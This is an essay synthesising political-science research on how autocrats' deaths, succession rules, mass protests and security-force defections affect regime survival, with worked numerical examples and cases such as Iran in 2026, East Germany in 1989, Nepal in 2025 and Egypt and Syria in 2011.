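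The 13-point difference could partly reflect the effects of failed attempts, for example if rulers who survive become more repressive. In a more speculative analysis, Jones and Olken compared years with attempts to similar years without them. They concluded that successful attempts accounted for most of the difference, but that failed ones slightly reduced the chance of democracy. Because three quarters of attempts fail, the two effects roughly cancel out. If a killing added 10 points and a failure subtracted 3, the average attempt would add only a quarter of a point. Successful assassinations also made small armed conflicts worse.

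### Why the two findings are compatible

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare a ruler's death with other ways of losing power, while Jones and Olken compare it with the ruler staying in power. A death can be less disruptive than a coup but more disruptive than the ruler staying in power.

If, to invent percentages that fit the 13-point difference, democracy followed 2 percent of failed assassinations and 15 percent of successful ones, 85 percent of the countries whose autocrats were killed would still not become democracies. The table's figures imply that about 26 percent of exits other than death led to democracy by the following year (46 percent of the 57 percent in which the regime collapsed). In this example, a ruler's death would make democracy more likely than the ruler's survival would, but less likely than other exits do.

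The two studies also cover different kinds of death. A natural death usually comes late in a long reign, and insiders have often had time to prepare for it. An assassination comes without warning, often during a war or another crisis, and may kill a ruler whose regime was never very secure.

### The danger before the death

A ruler may be in more danger while he is dying than his regime is after his death. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) explains this with selectorate theory, in which supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards.

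In the earlier example, a ruler needed 100 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. A supporter of a healthy, established ruler can expect to keep his place but would have only a 10 percent chance of keeping it under a challenger, so loyalty gives him a 90-point advantage. If the ruler has only a 50 percent chance of surviving the next period, the supporter's chance of keeping his place drops to 55 percent (the 50 percent chance that the ruler lives, plus half of the 10 percent chance he would have under a new one). This halves his advantage from loyalty to 45 points.

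A ruler who needs 500 supporters has less to lose from illness. His supporters' advantage drops from 50 points to 25, and each place in his coalition is already worth less because a government with a large coalition spends more on things that benefit everyone.

To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used data on leaders' health that separate chronic conditions such as cancer, which insiders would probably notice, from sudden ones such as infections. They found that leaders whom others could expect to die soon were much more likely to be overthrown, especially in autocracies. Economic growth improved under these leaders, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that sick leaders are overthrown because they govern badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think these leaders were working harder to stay in office.

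The Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines are their examples of sick rulers whose supporters stood by while crowds brought them down. The Shah is a doubtful example, since he kept his cancer secret from almost everyone and it isn't clear how many of his officers knew. The data have a similar weakness, because the ruler's medical history is used as a proxy for what insiders knew.

The 87 percent figure covers only deaths in office, so it leaves out every ruler whose illness led to his overthrow before he died. The Shah, for example, is excluded because he died in exile in 1980, eighteen months after he fled.

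### The trouble with naming an heir

If a ruler has no chosen successor, his supporters expect a struggle when he dies, and some may be tempted to strike first. He could reassure them by naming an heir who will keep rewarding them. But an heir gains allies and status of his own, and he takes power sooner if he overthrows the ruler. In 1952 John Herz called this the crown-prince problem.

Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, solves both problems by providing a clear heir who is young enough to wait. Suppose a king of 65 will live to 80. His 62-year-old brother would inherit at 77, but his 35-year-old son would inherit at 50. Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea in *Delivering Stability* (2014), using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states left the succession open by letting nobles elect the king, while others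 passed the throne to the king's next brother, who was a clear heir but could not wait long. Monarchs lost their thrones to challengers less often under primogeniture.

Primogeniture spread during centuries when European rulers were also becoming safer for other reasons. Murders of rulers fell from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth, according to Manuel Eisner's figures, which Kokkonen and Sundell cite. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to primogeniture, although Kokkonen and Sundell report that it has a similar advantage in today's absolute monarchies.

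*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), their later study, gives more convincing evidence of the effect of a ruler's death, because the timing of a natural death has little to do with politics. It covers 28 European states over 800 years and finds that natural deaths of monarchs substantially raised the risk of civil war, but that primogeniture reduced that risk. A ruler's death can therefore be very dangerous where nobody has settled who comes next.

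### Sons and succession rules today

Dictators who aren't kings sometimes try to hand power to their sons. Jason Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) examined 258 such rulers since the Second World War and found 22 cases where a son might have inherited. The outcome depended mostly on whether the ruling party predated the ruler. Of the seven rulers who came before their parties, five groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the 15 cases where the party came first, only three sons did, because the successor usually rose through the party. Whether the ruler or the party came first correctly predicts 17 of the 22 outcomes.

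Brownlee argues that insiders who have never chosen a leader together would rather accept a son than fight over the job. Brothers and other relatives are riskier heirs. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983 and later passed power to his son Bashar. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in 1979 despite being eighteen years younger, so a large age gap doesn't guarantee that an heir will wait.

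Formal succession rules may have the same effect even without a son to inherit power. Frantz and Stein find in *Countering Coups* that these rules protect dictators from coup attempts by giving some ambitious insiders more to gain from waiting than from plotting. Suppose a minister values winning power at 10 and a failed coup at −5, and a coup has a 40 percent chance of success. Plotting is then worth 1 on average. If waiting gives him only a 5 percent chance of power, it is worth 0.5, so he plots. If a succession rule raises that chance to 60 percent, waiting is worth 6, so he waits and other plotters lose a potential ally.

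*Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) argues that constitutional rules matter more for peaceful succession than parties or heredity do. A rule has to protect the ruler while he is alive and give his successor enough authority to take over. Insiders don't always follow these rules. In Uzbekistan they passed over the constitutional successor. In Togo in 2005, the speaker of parliament should have become interim president, but he was abroad and couldn't get home, and the dead president's son took power.

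Rulers who already feel safe may also be more willing to name a successor, which would make heirs look more protective than they are. Naming one can backfire. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up Kazakhstan's presidency in 2019 but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022 his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, used a wave of protests to force him out of that post. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz add that insiders turned against Hosni Mubarak over his apparent plan to install his son, and later against Mugabe over his apparent plan to install his wife.

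### Iran after Khamenei

The Islamic Republic's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, died of natural causes in 1989, and the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, replaced him with Ali Khamenei. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, aged 86. The strikes also killed about 40 other senior officials, according to CBS News' *Iran names new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, Iranian state media reports*. An interim council governed until 8 March, when the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. Mojtaba had never held a government post, but he had been influential in his father's office and was close to the Revolutionary Guards, the ideological branch of the armed forces.

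The regime was still in power in early December 2026, but its new leader had not appeared in public. Iranian officials cite security concerns for his absence (ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026), while Israeli officials told Perry (*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, 2026) that he was badly wounded. He communicates through written messages, including one on 26 November. The constitution provides for a temporary council if the leader can't do his job, but as of mid-November *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* (Outlook India) had found no official announcement that anyone had used this procedure.

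The Guards have gained influence. In August Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. NDTV's *ईरान पर मोजतबा खामेनेई करते जा रहे पकड़ मजबूत* reports that he has since appointed officials to cover food, energy and infrastructure, which the elected government's ministers already handle. Formally, the president still chairs the council, and its decisions need the supreme leader's approval.

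Observers disagree about how much Mojtaba decides. NDTV says he is tightening his grip, citing his order to reorganize the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, and the recent recognition of his religious authority by at least six senior clerics. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026) reports the view of Reinhard Schulze, a scholar of Islam, that six men led by Guards figures make the main decisions and use the leader's name to legitimize them. Schulze calls this an assessment of informal power, and he can't prove that the six act as a body. Outsiders can't verify who writes the messages and orders, so the same evidence fits both accounts.

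Iran is an imperfect test of the research on rulers' deaths. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied natural deaths, but Iran's ruler was killed, and the effect of his death can't be separated from the effects of the war and the loss of so many other officials. Still, the regime survived the first nine months even though mass protests in January had put it in a higher-risk group. The Assembly had the authority to choose a new leader and had done so before. Its choice of the ruler's son is more surprising, since Brownlee found that sons rarely inherit where an established organization can pick someone else. The Assembly is not a ruling party, however, so that finding may not apply. It is too early to look for the effect on democracy that Jones and Olken found, because they measured it over periods of up to ten years.

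Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, Iran has so far had only a change of leader. But those rules depend on who makes the most important decisions. If the Guards turn out to have taken over from the clerics, researchers may eventually record that insiders ended the clerical regime in 2026, even though its offices and constitution remained in place.

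## When do mass uprisings bring a regime down?

The Islamic Republic of Iran survived mass protests in January 2026, but the Shah's monarchy did not survive those of 1978. Hardly anyone had expected the monarchy to fall. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) recounts that a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure sixteen months before he fled. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Similarly, in early 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see a revolution in Russia.

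Kuran, an economist, argues that these revolutions came as a surprise because people who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification.

### Why people wait for others

In Kuran's model, each person knows his support is too small to decide who governs. He picks a side by weighing how each side would reward or punish him against the discomfort of pretending to believe something he doesn't.

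To simplify the equations, suppose a man's score for each side is the share of the population that publicly supports it plus the strength of his private preference for it. His private preference is 0.8 for the opposition and 0.2 for the government. When 20 percent of people publicly support the opposition and 80 percent support the government, both sides score 1.0, so he switches to the opposition if it grows any further. If the government then starts punishing dissent, and this lowers his score for the opposition by 0.4, he doesn't switch until the opposition's public support passes 40 percent.

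That switching point is his threshold. Granovetter (1978) introduced the term to explain riots, in which "instigators" have a threshold of 0 percent and will riot even if nobody else does. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, applies the idea to an imaginary society of ten people. Each number below is one person's threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be in opposition before that person joins.

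| | Thresholds of the ten people | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Society A, after one change | 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| Society B | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Society B, after the same change | 0, **10**, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

In society A, the first person protests alone. He is 10 percent of the population, which isn't enough to get anyone else to join. Then the second person has a bad experience with the government, and she is now willing to join when 10 percent are protesting instead of 20. She brings the opposition to 20 percent, which is enough for the third person to join. The third brings it to 30 percent, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until only the last person is still at home. In society B, the third person needs 30 percent instead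 of 20, so after the same bad experience the protest stops at two people.

Before the change, the two societies look identical from outside, each with one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens. To tell them apart, an intelligence agency would need to know the third person's threshold, but he has good reason to lie about it and may not know it himself. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein, a legal scholar, notes that people who joined the Iranian Revolution were amazed that they had.

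After a revolution, the causes seem obvious because people can safely voice grievances they used to hide. Many who joined late also claim to have opposed the old regime all along, according to a summary of Kuran's argument in *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It).

The model can explain almost any outcome, which is its weakness. We can explain a crowd that grows by saying the thresholds were close together, and one that doesn't by saying there was a gap between them. But we can test the claim that uprisings surprise even the people who take part in them.

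### East Germany in 1989

The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany's second city, grew from a few hundred people to as many as half a million by early November 1989, according to The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall*. Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned on 18 October. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and in March 1990 voters removed the communists from government in a free election. A few months after the Wall opened, the Allensbach Institute, a polling organization, asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Seventy-six percent said it had surprised them completely, and 5 percent said they had expected it.

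Several events in 1989 had made East Germans more willing to protest. The government rigged local elections in May, Poland's Solidarity movement won an election in June, and Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, which let tens of thousands of East Germans leave for the West. Then, on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot, which made joining the next march far less frightening.

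The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the crowds' growth differently. In Kuran's model, numbers mainly make protest safer and more rewarding, while Lohmann argued that people also learn from a demonstration how many others share their grievances. A protest by known dissidents reveals little, because they would protest anyway, but a crowd of ordinary workers suggests that the government has lost the support of much of the population. According to Armitage's *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, Lohmann's study followed 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles from 1989 to 1991, and the earliest protesters had strong grievances.

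A 2015 study by Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern found evidence against the idea that information drove the East German protests. Some districts, including the area around Dresden, could not receive West German television, which was showing the demonstrations. If people were waiting for news that others had joined, these districts should have protested less than the rest, but they didn't. News may have reached them by word of mouth or radio, so the result doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that a particular medium can matter less than it seems to.

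The thresholds also depended on whether Moscow would intervene. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. China's government had sent its army against protesters that June, so a communist regime facing huge crowds could still choose to shoot. Kuran's model explains how a crowd can form suddenly, but not why the government gives way to it.

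### Nonviolent and violent campaigns

Geddes and colleagues list 38 autocracies that popular uprisings ended, but a list of endings can't show how often uprisings fail. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including those that failed. Each campaign involved at least 1,000 people and tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had a clear effect on the outcome.

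Chenoweth and Stephan were strict about what counted as a victory for protesters. They excluded regime changes brought about by foreign troops, according to Robson (2019), *The '3.5% rule'*, a BBC Future article that the blog Really Duck Soup (2025) appears to repost. They also didn't count India's independence as evidence for nonviolence, because they thought Britain's dwindling military resources had been decisive.

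Chenoweth and Stephan found that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the size of the campaigns. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one, because people who are too old, too busy or too frightened to fight can still march or stop work. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include relatives of the soldiers sent to disperse it.

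### The 3.5 percent rule

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. In a country of 30 million, that is just over a million people. The figure became popular with activists as the "3.5 percent rule".

The 3.5% rule now has exceptions. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) reports that Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part, and describes the rule as a tendency instead of a law. A 1962 revolt in Brunei also failed, with about 4 percent taking part. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent.

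An unbroken run of successes was always weaker evidence than it sounded, because very few campaigns get that big. Even if such campaigns failed 14 percent of the time, there would be a 5 percent chance that 20 of them would all succeed.

A bigger problem is that a movement's peak turnout is partly a result of its success. In the threshold model, most people join because many others already have, so a movement passes 3.5 percent when people are already losing their fear of the government. An organizer who brought out 3.5 percent of the population without that wider loss of fear should not expect the same result. In a passage that Commons Library quotes, Chenoweth similarly describes the people in the streets as usually only the visible part of much broader support.

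### Fewer successes since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeed much less often than they used to. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) cites Chenoweth's finding that their success rate fell from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower group, have been defeated since 2010. Violent campaigns have done even worse, with only about 8 percent succeeding after 2010 in Chenoweth's data, so the decline doesn't mean that violence now works better than nonviolence.

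These are raw percentages, and a few unlucky years could change them, so Dahl and colleagues tested whether the effect of mass mobilization had really changed. They took every country that scored below 0.4 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy in a given year between 1900 and 2019, and estimated its chance of rising above 0.4 the next year, with and without a campaign of at least 1,000 people. A single constant effect didn't fit the whole period, so they let the effect vary from year to year.

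Mobilization made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with the strongest effect in the late 1990s. It had no detectable effect before or after that period. The low success rate of recent years may therefore be a return to normal after an unusual few decades.

The findings on rulers are different. For most of the twentieth century, mobilization made an autocrat more likely to lose office, even when democracy didn't follow. This effect faded after 2010 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Dahl and colleagues consider this a sharper break with the past. But the data end in 2019, leaving few years to study after the Arab Spring, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

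Three common explanations for the decline blame smaller crowds, social media and smarter governments.

Protest crowds have become smaller relative to population. Chenoweth reported in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy* that average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. If larger crowds are more likely to win, this decline would explain many of the recent failures. But if people stay home because they no longer believe protests work, the smaller crowds are partly a result of those failures.

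Social media lets a movement fill a square before it has leaders, funds or an agreed plan for the next month. It may also encourage movements to rely on demonstrations, although Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's finding that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more. People who credited Twitter and Facebook with the Arab Spring relied on threshold models, but Slee (2012) argues in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* that they left out important parts of the theory. Blaming the same platforms for later defeats could be just as hasty. Dahl and colleagues estimate that the effect of mobilization was already declining after the late 1990s, years before Facebook and Twitter existed, so social media can't have started the decline.

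Governments have had decades to learn from each other's mistakes, and they may have become more selective in their repression. They don't seem to have become more brutal overall. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of Chenoweth's figures, governments used some lethal violence against 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006, but mass killings became less frequent. In society A, a government doesn't have to frighten all ten people. If it had raised the third person's threshold from 20 to 30, the second person's change of heart would have led to two protesters instead of nine. Arresting organizers early, infiltrating meetings and cutting off the internet for a few days can all hinder the people who would join first, and AI surveillance could make those people easier to find.

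Dahl and colleagues found that changes in where campaigns took place, what the movements were like and whether governments used repression did not match the change in effectiveness. That counts against all three explanations, though least against the third, since data on whether a government used repression don't show how skilfully it did so. They think the explanation more likely involves the incentives of rulers and elites to support reform, and the international environment. This fits the timing of the strongest effects, which came when Soviet support for communist governments was collapsing and Western donors were pressing for elections. It is less helpful in explaining why crowds have become worse at removing rulers since 2010, because crowds could also remove rulers during the Cold War.

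### Disputes over the data

According to *3.5% rule*, an encyclopedia entry, Alexei Anisin argued that Chenoweth and Stephan's data left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, omissions that would make nonviolence look more effective than it was. Chenoweth and Christopher Shay have since added cases and corrected errors. In Chenoweth's 2020 article, which drew on 565 completed campaigns, 51 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of violent ones succeeded, almost the same rates as before. Omitted cases therefore don't explain the gap, although the data still exclude protests that police broke up before 1,000 people had joined.

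Anisin's second objection is harder to answer. Many uprisings that researchers call nonviolent included people who threw stones, burned cars or attacked police stations. The rule Robson describes counts any physical harm to people or property as violence. Applied strictly, it would leave very few large nonviolent campaigns, so coders had to judge whether a campaign was mainly nonviolent. In Egypt in 2011, for example, crowds burned dozens of police stations while the cameras were on the peaceful occupation of Tahrir Square. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalization in non-democracies.

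Chenoweth and Kurt Schock reported in 2015 that armed groups operating alongside a nonviolent campaign tended to reduce participation, and so the campaign's chances of success. But this answers only part of the objection, because a guerrilla group is very different from a few hundred young men with stones. Dahl and colleagues report that their results hold whether or not they exclude campaigns that involved violence.

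Finally, large protests may be more common against regimes that are already weak. Suppose weak regimes fall 60 percent of the time and strong ones 20 percent, whatever protesters do. If 80 percent of large protests but only 30 percent of small ones take place under weak regimes, regimes will fall after 52 percent of large protests and 32 percent of small ones, even though size has no effect.

When Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for regime type and state strength, nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often than violent ones. In 2017, Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder found that measurable conditions, such as a country's economy and political institutions, poorly predicted where nonviolent uprisings would begin. Those conditions should have predicted uprisings better if protesters were simply choosing visibly weak governments. Still, protesters may notice weaknesses that no data set records,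 for example by hearing a rumour that the garrison hasn't been paid. I think crowds probably have some effect of their own, since the East German leadership showed little sign of leaving before people marched, but the raw success rates probably exaggerate it.

### Nepal in 2025

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities. Many young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online. They marched on parliament on 8 September, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Protesters debated who should replace him on the chat platform Discord. On 12 September Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became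 interim prime minister, with an election to follow in March 2026.

More people came out after the killings, even though protest had become more dangerous. In Kuran's terms, the shootings must have made silence harder to bear, and this must have outweighed the added risk of protesting. Nobody could have known that in advance, and the police presumably expected the opposite. The crowds were also far smaller than the roughly one million people the 3.5 percent rule would require in Nepal.

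However, the government that fell was not an autocracy. Oli led a coalition in a parliament chosen in a competitive election in 2022, so Nepal was a democracy by the rules of Geddes and colleagues. Its V-Dem score was also well above 0.4, the dividing line Dahl and colleagues use. An elected prime minister who resigns can hope to return at the next election, so he has much less to lose by giving way than a dictator who expects prison or exile.

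Bangladesh in 2024 is a better recent test. V-Dem classed Sheikh Hasina's government as an electoral autocracy, and student-led protests that relied heavily on social media brought it down despite hundreds of deaths and an internet shutdown. One case doesn't reverse the trend since 2010, but it shows that mass protests can still remove an autocrat.

An earlier uprising in Nepal did end autocratic rule. King Gyanendra dismissed the elected government in 2002 and took direct control in 2005. In April 2006, after nearly three weeks of strikes and mass demonstrations, he gave power back to parliament.

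## When do soldiers and police refuse to defend a regime?

Whether a crowd in the capital can remove a ruler depends largely on whether the soldiers and police sent to disperse it obey. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 after her army declined to enforce a curfew. In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters, most of them within two days, and the regime survived.

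### An order that others must carry out

To clear protesters from a square by force, a ruler needs generals to pass on the order, officers to lead the units and soldiers to shoot. Their interests differ from his, and he can't watch all of them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Tofalvi (2012), a master's thesis on uprisings, applied the idea to armies and identified rewards and control as the two ways to keep soldiers loyal.

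Pay and the threat of punishment keep soldiers loyal only while they expect the ruler to stay in power. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, summarizes case studies of Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989. According to these studies, dictators fell when they could no longer credibly promise military leaders money and posts, or threaten them with serious punishment for defecting.

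Suppose a soldier is ordered to shoot unarmed people. He loses 10 if he picks the wrong side, through prison if he refuses and the regime survives, or a trial if he shoots and it falls. He loses nothing for picking the right side, but if he shoots, he loses another 4 to guilt, whoever wins. If the regime's chance of surviving is *p*, obeying is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 4 and refusing is worth −10*p*, so obeying is better for him only if *p* is above 70 percent. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how that threshold changes with his situation.

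| The soldier's situation | Chance of survival above which he obeys |
|---|---|
| Ordered to shoot unarmed strangers | 70% |
| Ordered to shoot armed rebels (no guilt) | 50% |
| Ordered to shoot people from his home town (guilt of 8) | 90% |
| Unarmed strangers, with a bonus worth 5 if the regime survives | 56% |
| Unarmed strangers, but he already faces trial for an earlier massacre if the regime falls | 40% |

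One refusal can cause others by changing what soldiers expect. Suppose all the units in the capital think the regime has an 85 percent chance of surviving. A locally recruited unit will obey only if that chance is at least 90 percent, so it refuses. The news lowers the other units' estimate to 65 percent, and since they need 70, they refuse too. If the ruler had promised them the bonus, they would have needed only 56 percent and kept shooting.

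This is close to Singh's account of coups, in which officers try to join the side they expect other officers to join. A ruler can therefore tolerate some disloyal units if he keeps them in barracks or stops other units from hearing about them. If machines could replace the soldiers, he would not have to worry about what soldiers expect each other to do.

Soldiers can also shirk without changing sides, for example by arriving late or aiming high. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support for it more likely. Desertion and joining the other side were more likely in violent campaigns.

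### What forty armies did

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 that they call "dictator's endgames". In each, a mostly peaceful mass movement demanded that the ruler or regime go, the police failed to contain it, and the ruler's survival came to depend on the army. A "loyalty shift" means the army stayed in its barracks or openly sided with the opposition, without taking power itself. The totals below come from their list of cases.

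| Army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy in place after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale repression | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 of 5 |

Armies were more likely to shoot than to stand aside. Most rulers whose armies shot still lost office within a year, though this didn't always mean the protesters had won. After Polish troops shot shipyard workers in 1970, party colleagues replaced the leader, Władysław Gomułka, but the party governed for another 19 years. In Libya, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

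Croissant and colleagues classified each army by its initial reaction, which is hard to do consistently. They count Iran in 1978 as repression, although the Shah's generals declared the army neutral in February 1979. But they count Romania in 1989 as a loyalty shift, even though soldiers fired on protesters in Timișoara before the army changed sides. The list also leaves out protests that the police crushed without needing the army, so it can't show how often security forces in general refuse orders.

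### How much does defection help an uprising?

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* estimated that defection by the security forces made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but found no significant effect for violent campaigns. It defined defection as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders, which excludes routine desertions.

The figure of 46 refers to the odds of success against failure, not the probability of success. If a campaign had a 20 percent chance of success, its odds would be one to four. Multiplying those odds by 46 would give 46 to four, a 92 percent chance, which is less than five times the original probability. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns. Among 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the equivalent figure was 4.4.

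Defection isn't essential either. It occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without it.

Soldiers may defect because the regime is already falling, so a correlation between defection and success doesn't show that defection helps uprisings succeed. Suppose 50 of 100 uprisings succeed, and security forces defect in 26 of the successes and one of the failures. The odds of success are 26 to 1 with defection and 24 to 49 without it, an odds ratio of about 53. The ratio would be the same if all 26 of those defections had come in the final days and changed nothing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causation, because their data don't record the order of events.

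Defection probably has some effect, since a ruler whose army won't defend him has few options left. But the effect must be smaller than the raw comparison suggests, and nobody has measured how much smaller.

### Which armies refuse?

Croissant and colleagues compared the armies that repressed protesters with those that didn't. Most of their counts are for armies with a particular feature. Subtracting these from the totals gives the counts for armies without it.

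| Feature | Repressed, where present | Repressed, where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler had filled the army with his own ethnic, regional or other group | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Army had a record of serious human-rights abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Ruler had built rival forces | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Protesters were diverse and similar to the soldiers | 15 of 34 (44%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

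Ethnic ties and past abuses fit the soldier's calculation above. An officer from the ruler's own minority may expect revenge if the regime falls, and one who has committed abuses may expect a trial even if he refuses to shoot this time. But the samples are small. If the army's make-up made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about one time in ten.

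Rival forces are one of the main tools for preventing coups, but they don't seem to make the army more willing to shoot, perhaps because regular officers resent them. Dworschak (2020) found that forces rulers create to prevent coups breed frustration and defection, while forces that specialize in different security tasks do not. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of his estimate, the chance of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76 to 14 percent when an average country has moderate instead of minimal specialization.

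Armies' willingness to repress protesters also depends on the type of regime. They did so in nine of 12 endgames under military rule, five of 14 under party rule and three of 12 under personalist rule. Officers who would negotiate an exit may still shoot when a crowd tries to throw them out, especially if they fear prosecution. That may explain why these figures seem to conflict with Geddes's argument that officers are often willing to return to barracks.

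Material privileges can make officers more or less likely to defend a regime. Officers who own businesses or control large budgets have more to lose from a revolution, but they may abandon the ruler if they think they can keep their privileges under his successor.

The cases below offer little evidence that conscripts refuse more often than volunteers, even though conscripts come from the same neighbourhoods as the protesters and have no military career to protect. Egypt and Syria both had conscript armies in 2011, and only Syria's attacked the protesters on a large scale. Bangladesh's soldiers, who refused in 2024, were all volunteers. Rulers also choose which units to send, so conscripts may never be ordered to attack protesters.

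Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that large crowds matter because they can provoke shifts in loyalty, as in Serbia in 2000. A bigger crowd makes it harder to punish everyone and easier to believe that the ruler will lose. Peacefulness should help too, because soldiers who face no danger have less reason to shoot. But Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant difference in defection between nonviolent and violent campaigns. Their measure may have been too crude, since it combined types of disloyalty that violence affects in opposite ways.

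### Egypt and Syria in 2011

Egypt's police lost control of central Cairo on 28 January 2011, and Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army's commanders announced that they would not use force against the protesters, and on 11 February the commanders took power. Syria's government sent elite army units against peaceful protesters that spring, and the country descended into civil war.

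The largest difference was who commanded the troops. The Assads had filled sensitive posts with relatives, fellow Alawites, members of other minorities and people from their home region, and they sent these officers against crowds that were mostly Sunni. The army had also killed thousands in Hama in 1982, so its commanders had reason to fear a new government. Mubarak had not filled the officer corps with people from one sect or region. Egypt's generals controlled businesses and land that they could reasonably hope to keep without him, and many disliked his apparent plan to make his son president.

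Many Syrian soldiers deserted, but mostly as individuals. Croissant and colleagues distinguish this from defection by the army as an institution. Desertion weakened Assad's army and gave the rebels trained men, but it left the most loyal units under his control.

Ethnic ties alone didn't make those units fight for a regime they expected to lose. In late 2024 rebels reached Damascus in less than two weeks because much of the army would not fight. Alawites still held many of the top posts, but soldiers' pay had become almost worthless and Assad's foreign backers were not going to rescue him again.

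Egypt's generals may have used the protests to get rid of a president and an heir they no longer wanted, rather than being won over by the crowd. They removed an elected president in 2013, and one of them, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, has ruled since 2014. In an essay that Dawson College reposted as *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth questions the kind of story in which a crowd wins over an army.

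### Bangladesh in August 2024

Cases after 2014 have to be studied one at a time, because these datasets don't cover them. *Dictators' endgames*, a 2024 book, still uses the 40 cases, which run only to 2014, and the newer data in Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, end in 2013.

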